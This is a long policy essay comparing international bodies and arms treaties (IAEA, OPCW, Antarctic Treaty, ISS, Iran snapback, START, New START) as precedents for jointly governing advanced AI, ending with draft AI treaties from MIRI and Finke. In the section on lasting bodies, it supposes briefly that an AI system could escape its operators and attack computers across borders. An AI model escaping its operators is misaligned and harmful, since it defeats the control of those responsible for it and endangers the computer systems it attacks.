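The IAEA is cited more often than any other institution as a model for governing AI. Its Board of Governors decides by majority, or by two thirds on matters such as the budget, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to find that Iran had broken its obligations. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it.

Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* credits the IAEA's success partly to a central staff independent enough of governments to be an honest broker. The agency's inspectors also have the expertise to audit both public and private installations. As an example of this independence, the paper cites the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted the United States in 2003 by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had not found the weapons Washington was looking for in Iraq. The United States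 invaded within two weeks. The episode shows that an inspectorate can resist pressure from its most powerful member, but that its findings may not change what that member does.

The Board can cut off technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where all members vote, suspend a country. For anything stronger, it has to report the case to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. The Board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed its first binding sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. For AI, a delay of three and a half years would be about as bad as no response.

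Critics say that the paths to disaster are clearer with nuclear technology than with AI, that AI spreads more easily, and that American efforts to contain nuclear technology did more good than any global institution. Backovsky and Bryson reply that AI also depends on physical equipment, and that American leadership worked because it came with an institution that others considered legitimate. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't deal with a bigger difference. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, and none of the five has to open its weapons programme to inspectors. They accept some IAEA inspections at civilian sites they have chosen. The IAEA is therefore good evidence that rival powers can jointly police other countries, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would let an agency police their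 own most valuable technology.

The OPCW comes closer, because the United States and Russia both joined it while holding enormous stocks of chemical weapons. Under inspection, Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

Its rules for surprise inspections are also the strongest that the great powers have accepted in a treaty covering nearly every country. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop it, which requires three quarters of all its members to find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, so the accused has no veto. If both have seats, 31 of the remaining 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them don't.

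No country has ever used this right to request an inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and it would look more hostile with each year that passes without one. It may also force the accuser to reveal what its spies know, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. The accused can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which is long enough to remove a small laboratory. If the inspectors then found nothing, a cheating country would have an official document in its favour.

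Britain did not request an inspection in Russia after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, though the poisoning would have been an obvious occasion for one. Britain blamed Russia, which had declared the year before that it had no chemical weapons left, but asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) only to identify the nerve agent.

An AI body might do slightly better, because nobody can move a large data center in 108 hours. An operator could still delete a model and its training records in minutes, so inspectors would need the chips or the building to keep records that the operator couldn't alter. The OPCW's thousands of routine inspections have gone more smoothly, probably because they don't require an accusation.

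The OPCW has also taken over work that a veto had stopped elsewhere. After Russia ended the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation name those responsible. It later blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and suspended Syria's voting rights, but it couldn't impose sanctions, which again would have needed the Security Council. Russia was often outvoted, and in November 2023 it failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council. Russia and China will probably remember this if offered a seat on an AI body that decides by majority.

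Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the states that do substantial research in Antarctica, now 29, make new rules by consensus, so each has a veto. But any of them can send its own observers to any station at any time, without a vote or permission. The United States inspected Soviet stations there in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union would not allow foreign inspectors at home.

A veto over new rules works well alongside each state's right to inspect the others. A state that fears being outvoted can block new obligations, but it can't block inspections that could reveal a breach. However, the veto makes the rules hard to update. In 2022, for example, China alone blocked special protection for emperor penguins under the Antarctic Treaty. Unlike that treaty, an AI treaty couldn't survive years without an update.

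The Soviet Union accepted this degree of openness largely because it had nothing in Antarctica worth hiding. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off hardly arises when inspectors learn only how many scientists live at a station. An AI agreement could easily copy this rule, but data centers hold the kind of secrets that make governments refuse inspections.

### A station that neither side could run alone

The International Space Station is the best example of rivals depending on each other's hardware. Russian modules provided most of the engine power that kept the station in orbit, while American equipment supplied the gyroscopes that held it steady and much of its electricity. Each partner legally controls its own modules and can leave on one year's notice, but for most of the station's life neither Russia nor the United States could have kept it flying without the other.

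The International Space Station partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028. Leaving would have halted Russia's human spaceflight programme for years, because it had no other station to send crews to.

China isn't a partner in the International Space Station. A 2011 American law largely bars NASA from working directly with Chinese agencies, and China built a station of its own. An AI project that begins with only some of the great powers could have a similar result, since exclusion gives the country left out a reason to become self-sufficient.

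Dependence also tends to fade. After the last space shuttle flew in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only in Russian capsules. SpaceX ended that in 2020, and its spacecraft have since raised the station's orbit as well. The same would probably happen with the licensed chips described at the start, which would stop working without signatures from both Washington and Beijing. Each government would have a strong incentive to develop chips that worked without the other's signature, and an agreement resting on mutual dependence would last only until one of them succeeded.

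### The Iran deal's reverse veto

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States agreed to lift sanctions. Western governments worried that Iran would cheat and Russia or China would then veto new UN sanctions. The negotiators solved this by having the Security Council vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, so that a veto would bring them back.

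Under Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on whether to continue the *lifting* of sanctions. If it didn't pass a resolution to do so, all six of its earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force automatically. Members couldn't avoid the vote by refusing to propose a text, because the Council's president had to submit one if no other member had done so within ten days.

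Normally Russia could have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions. But under the mechanism diplomats called "snapback", keeping the old sanctions from returning required nine Security Council votes and no veto, so a veto by Britain, France or the United States was enough to bring them back. The right to use snapback expired after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first to try to trigger snapback, in August 2020. President Trump had taken the country out of the deal in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members replied that a state that had left the deal couldn't use its powers, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored a month later, but almost every other country ignored the declaration. Snapback was automatic on paper, but in practice other states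 still had to accept that the process had begun.

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit and close to weapons grade. It had also cut back its cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. The three governments offered to delay if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. They decided that it had not done enough, and on 28 August they notified the Council. Waiting longer was risky because in October Russia would hold the Council's presidency and their right would expire.

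On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, while nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The three western permanent members voted no both times, but technically these votes were not vetoes. *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. Each draft received only four of the nine votes it needed. The reversal still mattered, because if the three Europeans had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, a Russian or Chinese veto would have stopped them whatever the majority thought.

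Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans' notification was void because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October the two countries joined Iran in a letter declaring that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired. Most western governments treat the sanctions as binding law, but Russia and China, two of the three powers that would have to control advanced AI, say the sanctions don't exist.

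The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Their return also restored a Council committee and authorised a panel of experts to monitor compliance, according to Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. The reverse veto did not cover the panel's renewal, which Russia and China vetoed on 17 September 2026, with 11 members in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The sanctions therefore remain in force without the experts who would report violations. In the General Assembly debate that followed, China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", as Global Issues reports.

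Snapback worked in law as its designers intended, but its practical effect is less clear. It didn't bring the inspectors back or prevent another war, which began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. The threat of snapback may have restrained Iran earlier, since Iran kept to the limits for some years, but Iran also had sanctions relief to lose. After the American withdrawal took away most of that relief, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, even though snapback could still be used for another six years.

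The design was also one-sided, with an automatic penalty for Iran but none for a great power that walked out. China and Russia would be very unlikely to accept an AI agreement built that way, and an American government might not accept one that penalized the United States for leaving.

A reverse veto could still be useful for AI if the states that support a penalty can carry it out themselves. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop supplying chips and chip-making machines to China without Russia's help. They couldn't cut Russia off if China kept selling to it, and no council vote would force China to stop. China and Russia would have very little to withhold from the United States.

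### What the lasting bodies have in common

The bodies that worked best had narrow tasks. Controllers in Berlin kept aircraft apart, and the space station's partners kept a crew alive. Their members needed the service every day and would have noticed within hours if it stopped. Neither body changed the balance of power, so a government could cooperate without worrying that its rival would gain an advantage.

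The Security Council has lasted even longer, with a broad task and very high stakes. The great powers stay in it because it can't act against them. A joint body can survive because its members find it useful or because it can't harm them, so its survival alone isn't evidence that it controls anything.

Some tasks in controlling AI resemble air traffic control. If an AI system escaped its operators and began attacking computers across borders, Washington and Beijing would both want to know quickly whose it was and whether the other side had launched it on purpose. Engineers from both countries could staff a joint office and exchange this information under rules agreed in advance. The office would rarely need to vote, so a veto would do little to disrupt its work.

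Limiting advanced AI is a different kind of task because the members would have to decide which systems are too dangerous to build, and their decision would affect their economies and armies. They also would not need the limit from day to day. If the body were deadlocked for a month, no daily service would stop, and a government that wanted to race would welcome the deadlock. Shared hardware keys could make the members depend on each other daily, but each side would try to escape that dependence, as with the space station.

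Chemical weapons are the closest case to AI in military stakes, though not a very close one. By the time the United States and Russia agreed to destroy theirs, nuclear weapons had made them largely unnecessary for deterrence, and old stockpiles were expensive and dangerous to keep. Governments expect AI, by contrast, to become more valuable every year. The chemical weapons ban would be stronger evidence that rivals could jointly control AI if the two countries had agreed to it when they thought gas would decide the next war.

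Some people hope that a modest AI office would grow into something stronger, as the IAEA did. The IAEA began in 1957 mainly to promote civilian nuclear power, gained much wider inspection duties after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and obtained stronger rights in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed a secret programme in Iraq. That took four decades, and the great powers supported it because the new rules mostly bound other countries. The Berlin Air Safety Centre operated for almost 45 years without expanding beyond air safety.

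### The bodies that were never created

All of these comparisons have the selection problem that Fearon's model implies for treaties, because governments mostly create joint bodies where they already expect to agree. Rejected proposals usually leave few records, though the 1946 plan for atomic energy left an extensive public one.

Looking only at the joint bodies that rival powers created can make success on hard subjects seem more likely than it is. In an invented example, rival powers consider 40 joint bodies, 20 for easy subjects and 20 for hard ones. They create 15 of the easy ones, of which 12 last, and 2 of the hard ones, of which 1 lasts. Of the 17 bodies created, 13 last, or 76%. But only 1 of the 20 proposals on hard subjects, or 5%, leads to a lasting body.

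Nobody knows how many proposals have failed. Some disappeared because governments found another solution or stopped caring about the problem, and those shouldn't count as failures. Even so, the bias is probably worst for proposals like joint control of AI, which ask great powers to limit something they expect to need.

The contrast between the Allied Control Council and the Air Safety Centre is less affected by this bias, because the same four powers created both within months of each other and the Council failed. It supports giving a joint body a narrow task and clear rules, and suggests that a council that had to settle the powers' main quarrel by unanimous vote would be unlikely to work.

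## Arms treaties among the United States, Russia and China

The joint bodies that lasted placed few limits on each great power's strength. Arms treaties limit that strength directly, yet the United States and Russia kept several of them for decades without a higher authority to enforce them.

Arms control treaties are rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly one every 17 months, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so great powers have limited themselves much less often. Most of the agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and Coe and Vaynman suspect that spy satellites and electronic eavesdropping are the reason. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance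 of advancing artificial intelligence* that the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for worldwide treaties, has produced none for more than a quarter of a century. Its 65 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

### How inspectors counted warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting weapons they could count from space. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites that had become available in between.

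The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of the missiles sat on trucks that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about its radar and stealth technology. The negotiators settled on much narrower access. At the one Soviet missile factory that American inspectors watched, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

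The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, covered the long-range missiles and bombers that the United States and Russia (in 1991, the Soviet Union) could use to strike each other. Under New START, each government gave the other a list of every missile and bomber twice a year, with its location and serial number. When an entry changed, for example because a missile was sent for repair, the owner had to notify the other side, usually within days. Each side could also make up to 18 visits a year to check the list.

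The inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of a visit, but they named the base only after they had landed. Their hosts then had to stop moving missiles at that base. When the inspectors arrived there, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose to show the warheads, which they had covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said one of the objects wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

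Checking one missile per visit was enough for this purpose because repeated visits would probably expose large-scale cheating. If a tenth of a country's missiles secretly carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding one, and twenty would have an 88% chance. Smaller-scale cheating would hardly have mattered between countries with more than a thousand warheads each. A limit on AI may not be able to tolerate small violations, since a single hidden training run could defeat its purpose.

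### The reductions

| Date | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, before START | About 10,600 | About 10,300 |
| December 2001, deadline for START's limit of 6,000 | About 5,900 | About 5,500 |
| February 2011, New START takes effect | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| February 2018, deadline for New START's limit of 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,444 |

The two treaties counted warheads differently, so the real fall between 2001 and 2011 was smaller than the table shows. The treaties also weren't the only cause. The Cold War had ended and Russia was short of money. In the autumn of 1991 both governments withdrew thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons through parallel promises, with no treaty or inspections. Russia was already below New START's warhead limit when the treaty took effect.

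Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute START to the diminishing value of extra warheads, which left neither country much reason to cheat or race. The treaties clearly did let each side know how many warheads the other had deployed, so neither had to arm for the worst case.

### Breaking a treaty and leaving one

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, partly using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The cover was plausible because much of the equipment that grows bacteria for weapons also makes vaccines.

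In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it, and under the Biological Weapons Convention it could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Defectors described the Soviet biological weapons programme from 1989 onwards, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

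The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, restricted defences against missiles so that neither side could hope to strike first and then block the reply. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States left because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

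The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. American officials say Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States made the accusation publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of deploying launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of such missiles, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

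New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following February. The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no provision for suspension. Putin promised to respect the treaty's limits, but without inspections or data the United States could no longer certify that Russia was complying.

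This record partly supports NIPP's complaint that Washington responds slowly to cheating. In the INF case, about six years passed between the first suspected tests and the public accusation, and another five before the United States left. The agreement in the repeated game described earlier could not survive a delay that long, even if cheating never won a permanent lead. Washington was much faster with New START, declaring Russia in breach within six months. Russia had openly turned the inspectors away, so Washington didn't need to weigh secret intelligence. A right to inspect therefore helps expose a breach even when inspectors are refused entry.

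The Krasnoyarsk case is evidence against NIPP's argument, because the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and eventually got the radar removed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that rivals can agree on arms control even when relations are tense.

### How much notice a state must give

| Treaty | Notice needed to leave | What the three powers did |
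|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | China never joined |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year | All three remain |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | All three remain |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | All three remain |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
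| START (1991) | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 6 months | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | All three remain |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

All ten treaties let a member leave. Under most of them, a departing member must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it judges for itself whether they have. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), which draws on *Exit, No Exit* by Koremenos and Nau (2010), gives two reasons why such clauses should help treaties attract members. A government can join more safely if it knows it can leave, and a long notice period makes it harder for other members to leave suddenly and take advantage.

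Most arms treaties let members withdraw on short notice, presumably because a government that thinks its survival is at stake won't agree to wait for years. Three to six months' notice was ample for nuclear missiles, which take years to develop, but it would be tight for AI, where the leaders are only months apart. A notice period also doesn't prevent a member from staying in and cheating. The United States has generally left treaties openly, but Moscow committed its most serious breaches while claiming to comply.

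### What has replaced New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. President Biden had already used the only extension the treaty allowed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating over its weapons that the treaty left out, such as shorter-range warheads and new exotic systems.

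Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty lapsed, the two sides reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, according to Lewis and Stein (2026) in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Six months later they were not talking. Kommersant reported in August that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

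The United States and Russia can expand their deployed forces quickly, because New START limited the warheads on missiles but let each side keep others in storage. Russia's envoy in Geneva said in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and refit some bombers for nuclear weapons, according to Vesti.ru. A treaty that required companies to switch off their AI chips, but let them keep the chips, would be just as easy to reverse.

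### Why China stays out of numerical limits

China has consistently rejected talks on three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes. At the start of 2025, outside experts estimated that China had about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 and Russia about 4,300, excluding retired ones.

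No formula for limiting warheads suits all three countries. An equal limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its force. If the limit were 600, the other two would have to give up over four fifths of theirs. A fixed ratio would make China's inferiority permanent. Japan accepted such a ratio in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it three tonnes of battleship for every five that Britain or the United States had, but it resented the arrangement and left in 1936. Inspections would also be riskier for China. A small force depends partly on concealment to survive an attack, so a list of locations would help an attacker more against 600 warheads than against 4,000.

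China belongs to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which apply the same ban to everyone, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises it as a nuclear power. But it objects to numerical limits that would keep it behind its rivals. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China and a similar lead in AI compute, so China would probably object to a freeze on compute for the same reason.

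The United States has insisted that the next treaty include China, which in effect gives China a veto over limits on American and Russian weapons. Russia would gain similar leverage if the United States and China refused to limit AI until Russia joined them.

### Whether a great power has ever given up a weapon it needed

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If they are right, a joint limit on advanced AI might be the first such case.

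Biological weapons fit their claim. British officials thought germs had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", so the nuclear powers were giving up something they could spare. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that governments signed without inspections because a breach wouldn't have threatened their survival. The Soviet case also supports the claim, since the size of Moscow's programme suggests that it valued these weapons more than London did, and it kept them.

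Missile defence is a less clear case. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the ABM Treaty limited the deployment of systems that wouldn't have changed the strategic balance anyway, and that the United States left once such systems began to look workable. But the treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Those bans lasted 30 years, although the Reagan administration spent billions on research into space-based defences and tried to reinterpret the text. However, both countries could still protect themselves by threatening retaliation. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, also finds that the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating the treaty, not only restraint, and his list of possible aims includes gaining an advantage.

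Nuclear testing is the hardest case for the claim. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, an obvious substitute. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans them everywhere. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can still block it. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

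The three powers stopped testing anyway, the Soviet Union in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and the pause lasted for decades. This limited the development of new weapons, because designers are reluctant to rely on untested warheads. The United States had a good substitute in supercomputers and data from more than a thousand tests. China had carried out only 45 tests, so its substitute was much poorer. I count China's restraint as a partial exception, though China already had working warheads and could deter an attack without better ones. The restraint may not last. In October 2025 President Trump called for the United States to test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

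The claim fits these cases, but it proves less than it seems to. "Ready substitute" is a loose term, and whenever a great power has given something up, a historian can usually find something else that did part of the job. There have also been few serious attempts. If there were five, each with a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in 20.

Advanced AI may also have a partial substitute in nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals will survive advanced AI, China, Russia and the United States could each still deter an attack without the best AI. But nuclear weapons can't replace what AI does for medicine, software or economic growth.

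### A technology that also runs an economy

Warheads earn no revenue, so the United States and Russia saved money by cutting theirs, and no industry outside the weapons business lost customers. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that governments own and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and have profits to protect. The success of START therefore provides very little evidence about whether governments would accept a limit that slowed their economic growth.

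Aircraft between the world wars are a closer match for AI. The great powers limited battleships but reached no agreement on air forces, because a factory that built airliners could soon build bombers. Coe and Vaynman report that inspectors in Germany after 1919 could tell the two apart, but Germany had to accept inspectors because it had lost the war, while Britain refused them.

Coe and Vaynman also consider a cruder solution for armies of the time, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies could have checked a total ban easily, since any vehicle would have been a violation, but countries would have had to give up cars and tractors. AI negotiators face a similar choice. Banning every large data center would be fairly easy to check from space but extremely expensive. Banning only the dangerous work inside them would cost far less, but inspectors would have to see what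 the chips were doing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, expect this difficulty to be greatest when the technology is also spread through the whole economy, as AI is.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging precedent. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants in all three countries, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty. But the convention lets chemical companies make almost everything they want to sell. A limit on AI might win similar support from AI companies if it stopped a few extreme training runs and left ordinary products alone. Their support would be much harder to win if they expected most of their future profits to come from the systems the treaty forbade.

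## Draft agreements for advanced AI and who decides in them

No arms treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be, but several researchers have drafted one that would. A draft is useful because writing one means settling questions that a general proposal can leave open, such as who may enter a building and what happens when two governments disagree. It can't show that China, Russia or the United States would sign it.

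The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and press every other country to join. They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, so MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) suggests starting with smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips on its own territory. Later they would warn each other of large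 training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

### What the MIRI draft forbids

Articles II and IV limit the compute that developers may use for training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may do it |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing, at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

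These limits would rule out training that companies have already done many times. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the permitted compute, and by 2025 some 30 models had used more than ten times the limit. Companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for surprises and better algorithms.

Article V would require that, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. An unmonitored cluster of exactly 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so its owner could break the reporting rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

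Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. Near the 16-chip limit, each country would depend on the other's police to find clusters, and a government that wanted to cheat could tell its police not to look.

Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every AI chip from the factory to the data center. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy any. Even members would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines, because otherwise a country could join, build its own factories and then leave. Either power could therefore stop the Netherlands from selling its machines to another member.

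Article VII puts inspectors permanently in the declared data centers and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't check. Article VIII forbids or restricts research into better AI chips and better methods of training general-purpose systems, but allows research on uses such as medical diagnosis. To enforce this, Article IX lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors inside organizations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research.

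### Two governments with a veto each

Article III gives final decisions to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only if both agree, and either can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that does the daily work. Amendments need the consent of both governments and then bind every member, including those that opposed them.

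If delay would be dangerous, the agency's head, the Director-General, can change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research without waiting for the Council. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Suppose researchers discover a method that halves the compute needed for a given system, and the Director-General halves the training limits the same day. If Beijing approves the new limits but Washington doesn't, the old ones return after 30 days, even though the discovery has made them only half as strict.

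Either power can also stop a mid-sized system by withholding its inspector's signature.

### A suspected breach, step by step

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company is training a forbidden system in an undeclared data center. The table follows the case through Articles X, XI and XII.

| Step | What the draft requires | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing gathers evidence from satellites and an American whistleblower | Washington may not hide the site from satellites or punish the whistleblower | Nobody |
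| Beijing asks for an explanation | Washington acknowledges within 36 hours and answers within five days | Nobody, though Washington can deny everything |
| The Council orders an inspection | Both governments agree, and Washington then opens the site within 24 hours | Washington |
| The agency picks the inspectors | The accuser and the accused both approve them | Washington |
| The Council finds a breach | Both governments agree | Washington |
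| The Council orders the company to give up its chips | Both governments agree | Washington |
| Beijing acts alone | It has credible evidence and tries milder measures first if there is time | Nobody |
| The Council condemns Beijing's action as excessive | Both governments agree | Beijing |

If Washington accused Beijing, the same rules would let Beijing block the inspection. No article requires an accused power to abstain.

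Article XII allows a member to act alone against an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft calls these responses Protective Actions, and they range from sabotaging computers to bombing a data center. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the government that took it can veto any criticism.

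Under the draft, a government could therefore easily block an inspection, and an attack would be hard to condemn on legal grounds. An innocent government would have good reason to let inspectors in, since refusing could bring an attack. But a guilty one might doubt that its rival would bomb a nuclear power based only on its own intelligence, with no inspectors' report to show anyone else. Governments could place little trust in a promise not to retaliate once missiles had landed in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

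The draft agreement caps inspections at 20 a year in any one country. It would help to let either Council member order some of those as surprise visits, without the other's consent.

A breach at a declared data center would be harder to hide, because inspectors would already be there. The agency could order the operator to stop training, but the accused government could veto that order too. If the data center were in a third country, the accused government would have no vote, so only Washington and Beijing would have to agree.

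### How an agreement would end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. A member may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or destroy all its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and the remaining members may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found. Arms treaties normally require only written notice and a few months' wait, but to leave this agreement the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI compute while Chinese officials watched. A government determined to leave would probably keep its chips and risk the other members' response.

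Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from the opposite concern and holds that the design should protect sovereignty. Finke reasons that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. Of four criteria for deciding when to loosen a limit, Finke ranks sovereignty second, after whether the test for loosening it tracks the real danger, with ease of verification third and precedent last.

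Finke would have the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely training larger systems, which the parties would then have to accept. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research and added binding limits two years later. Finke's version puts the limits in place immediately and postpones only the terms for relaxing them.

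Postponing the terms makes sense because the obvious tests are all flawed. If the limit could rise after some years without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A council of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments it advised, and those governments would then feel they had given up too much sovereignty.

The two drafts have opposite defaults if the parties fail to agree. The limits in MIRI's draft stay until Washington and Beijing both agree to raise them, so the more cautious power can keep them indefinitely. The limits in Finke's draft end unless the parties agree on something else, so a government that would rather race only has to wait. Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, which would make a sudden race more likely when it ended.

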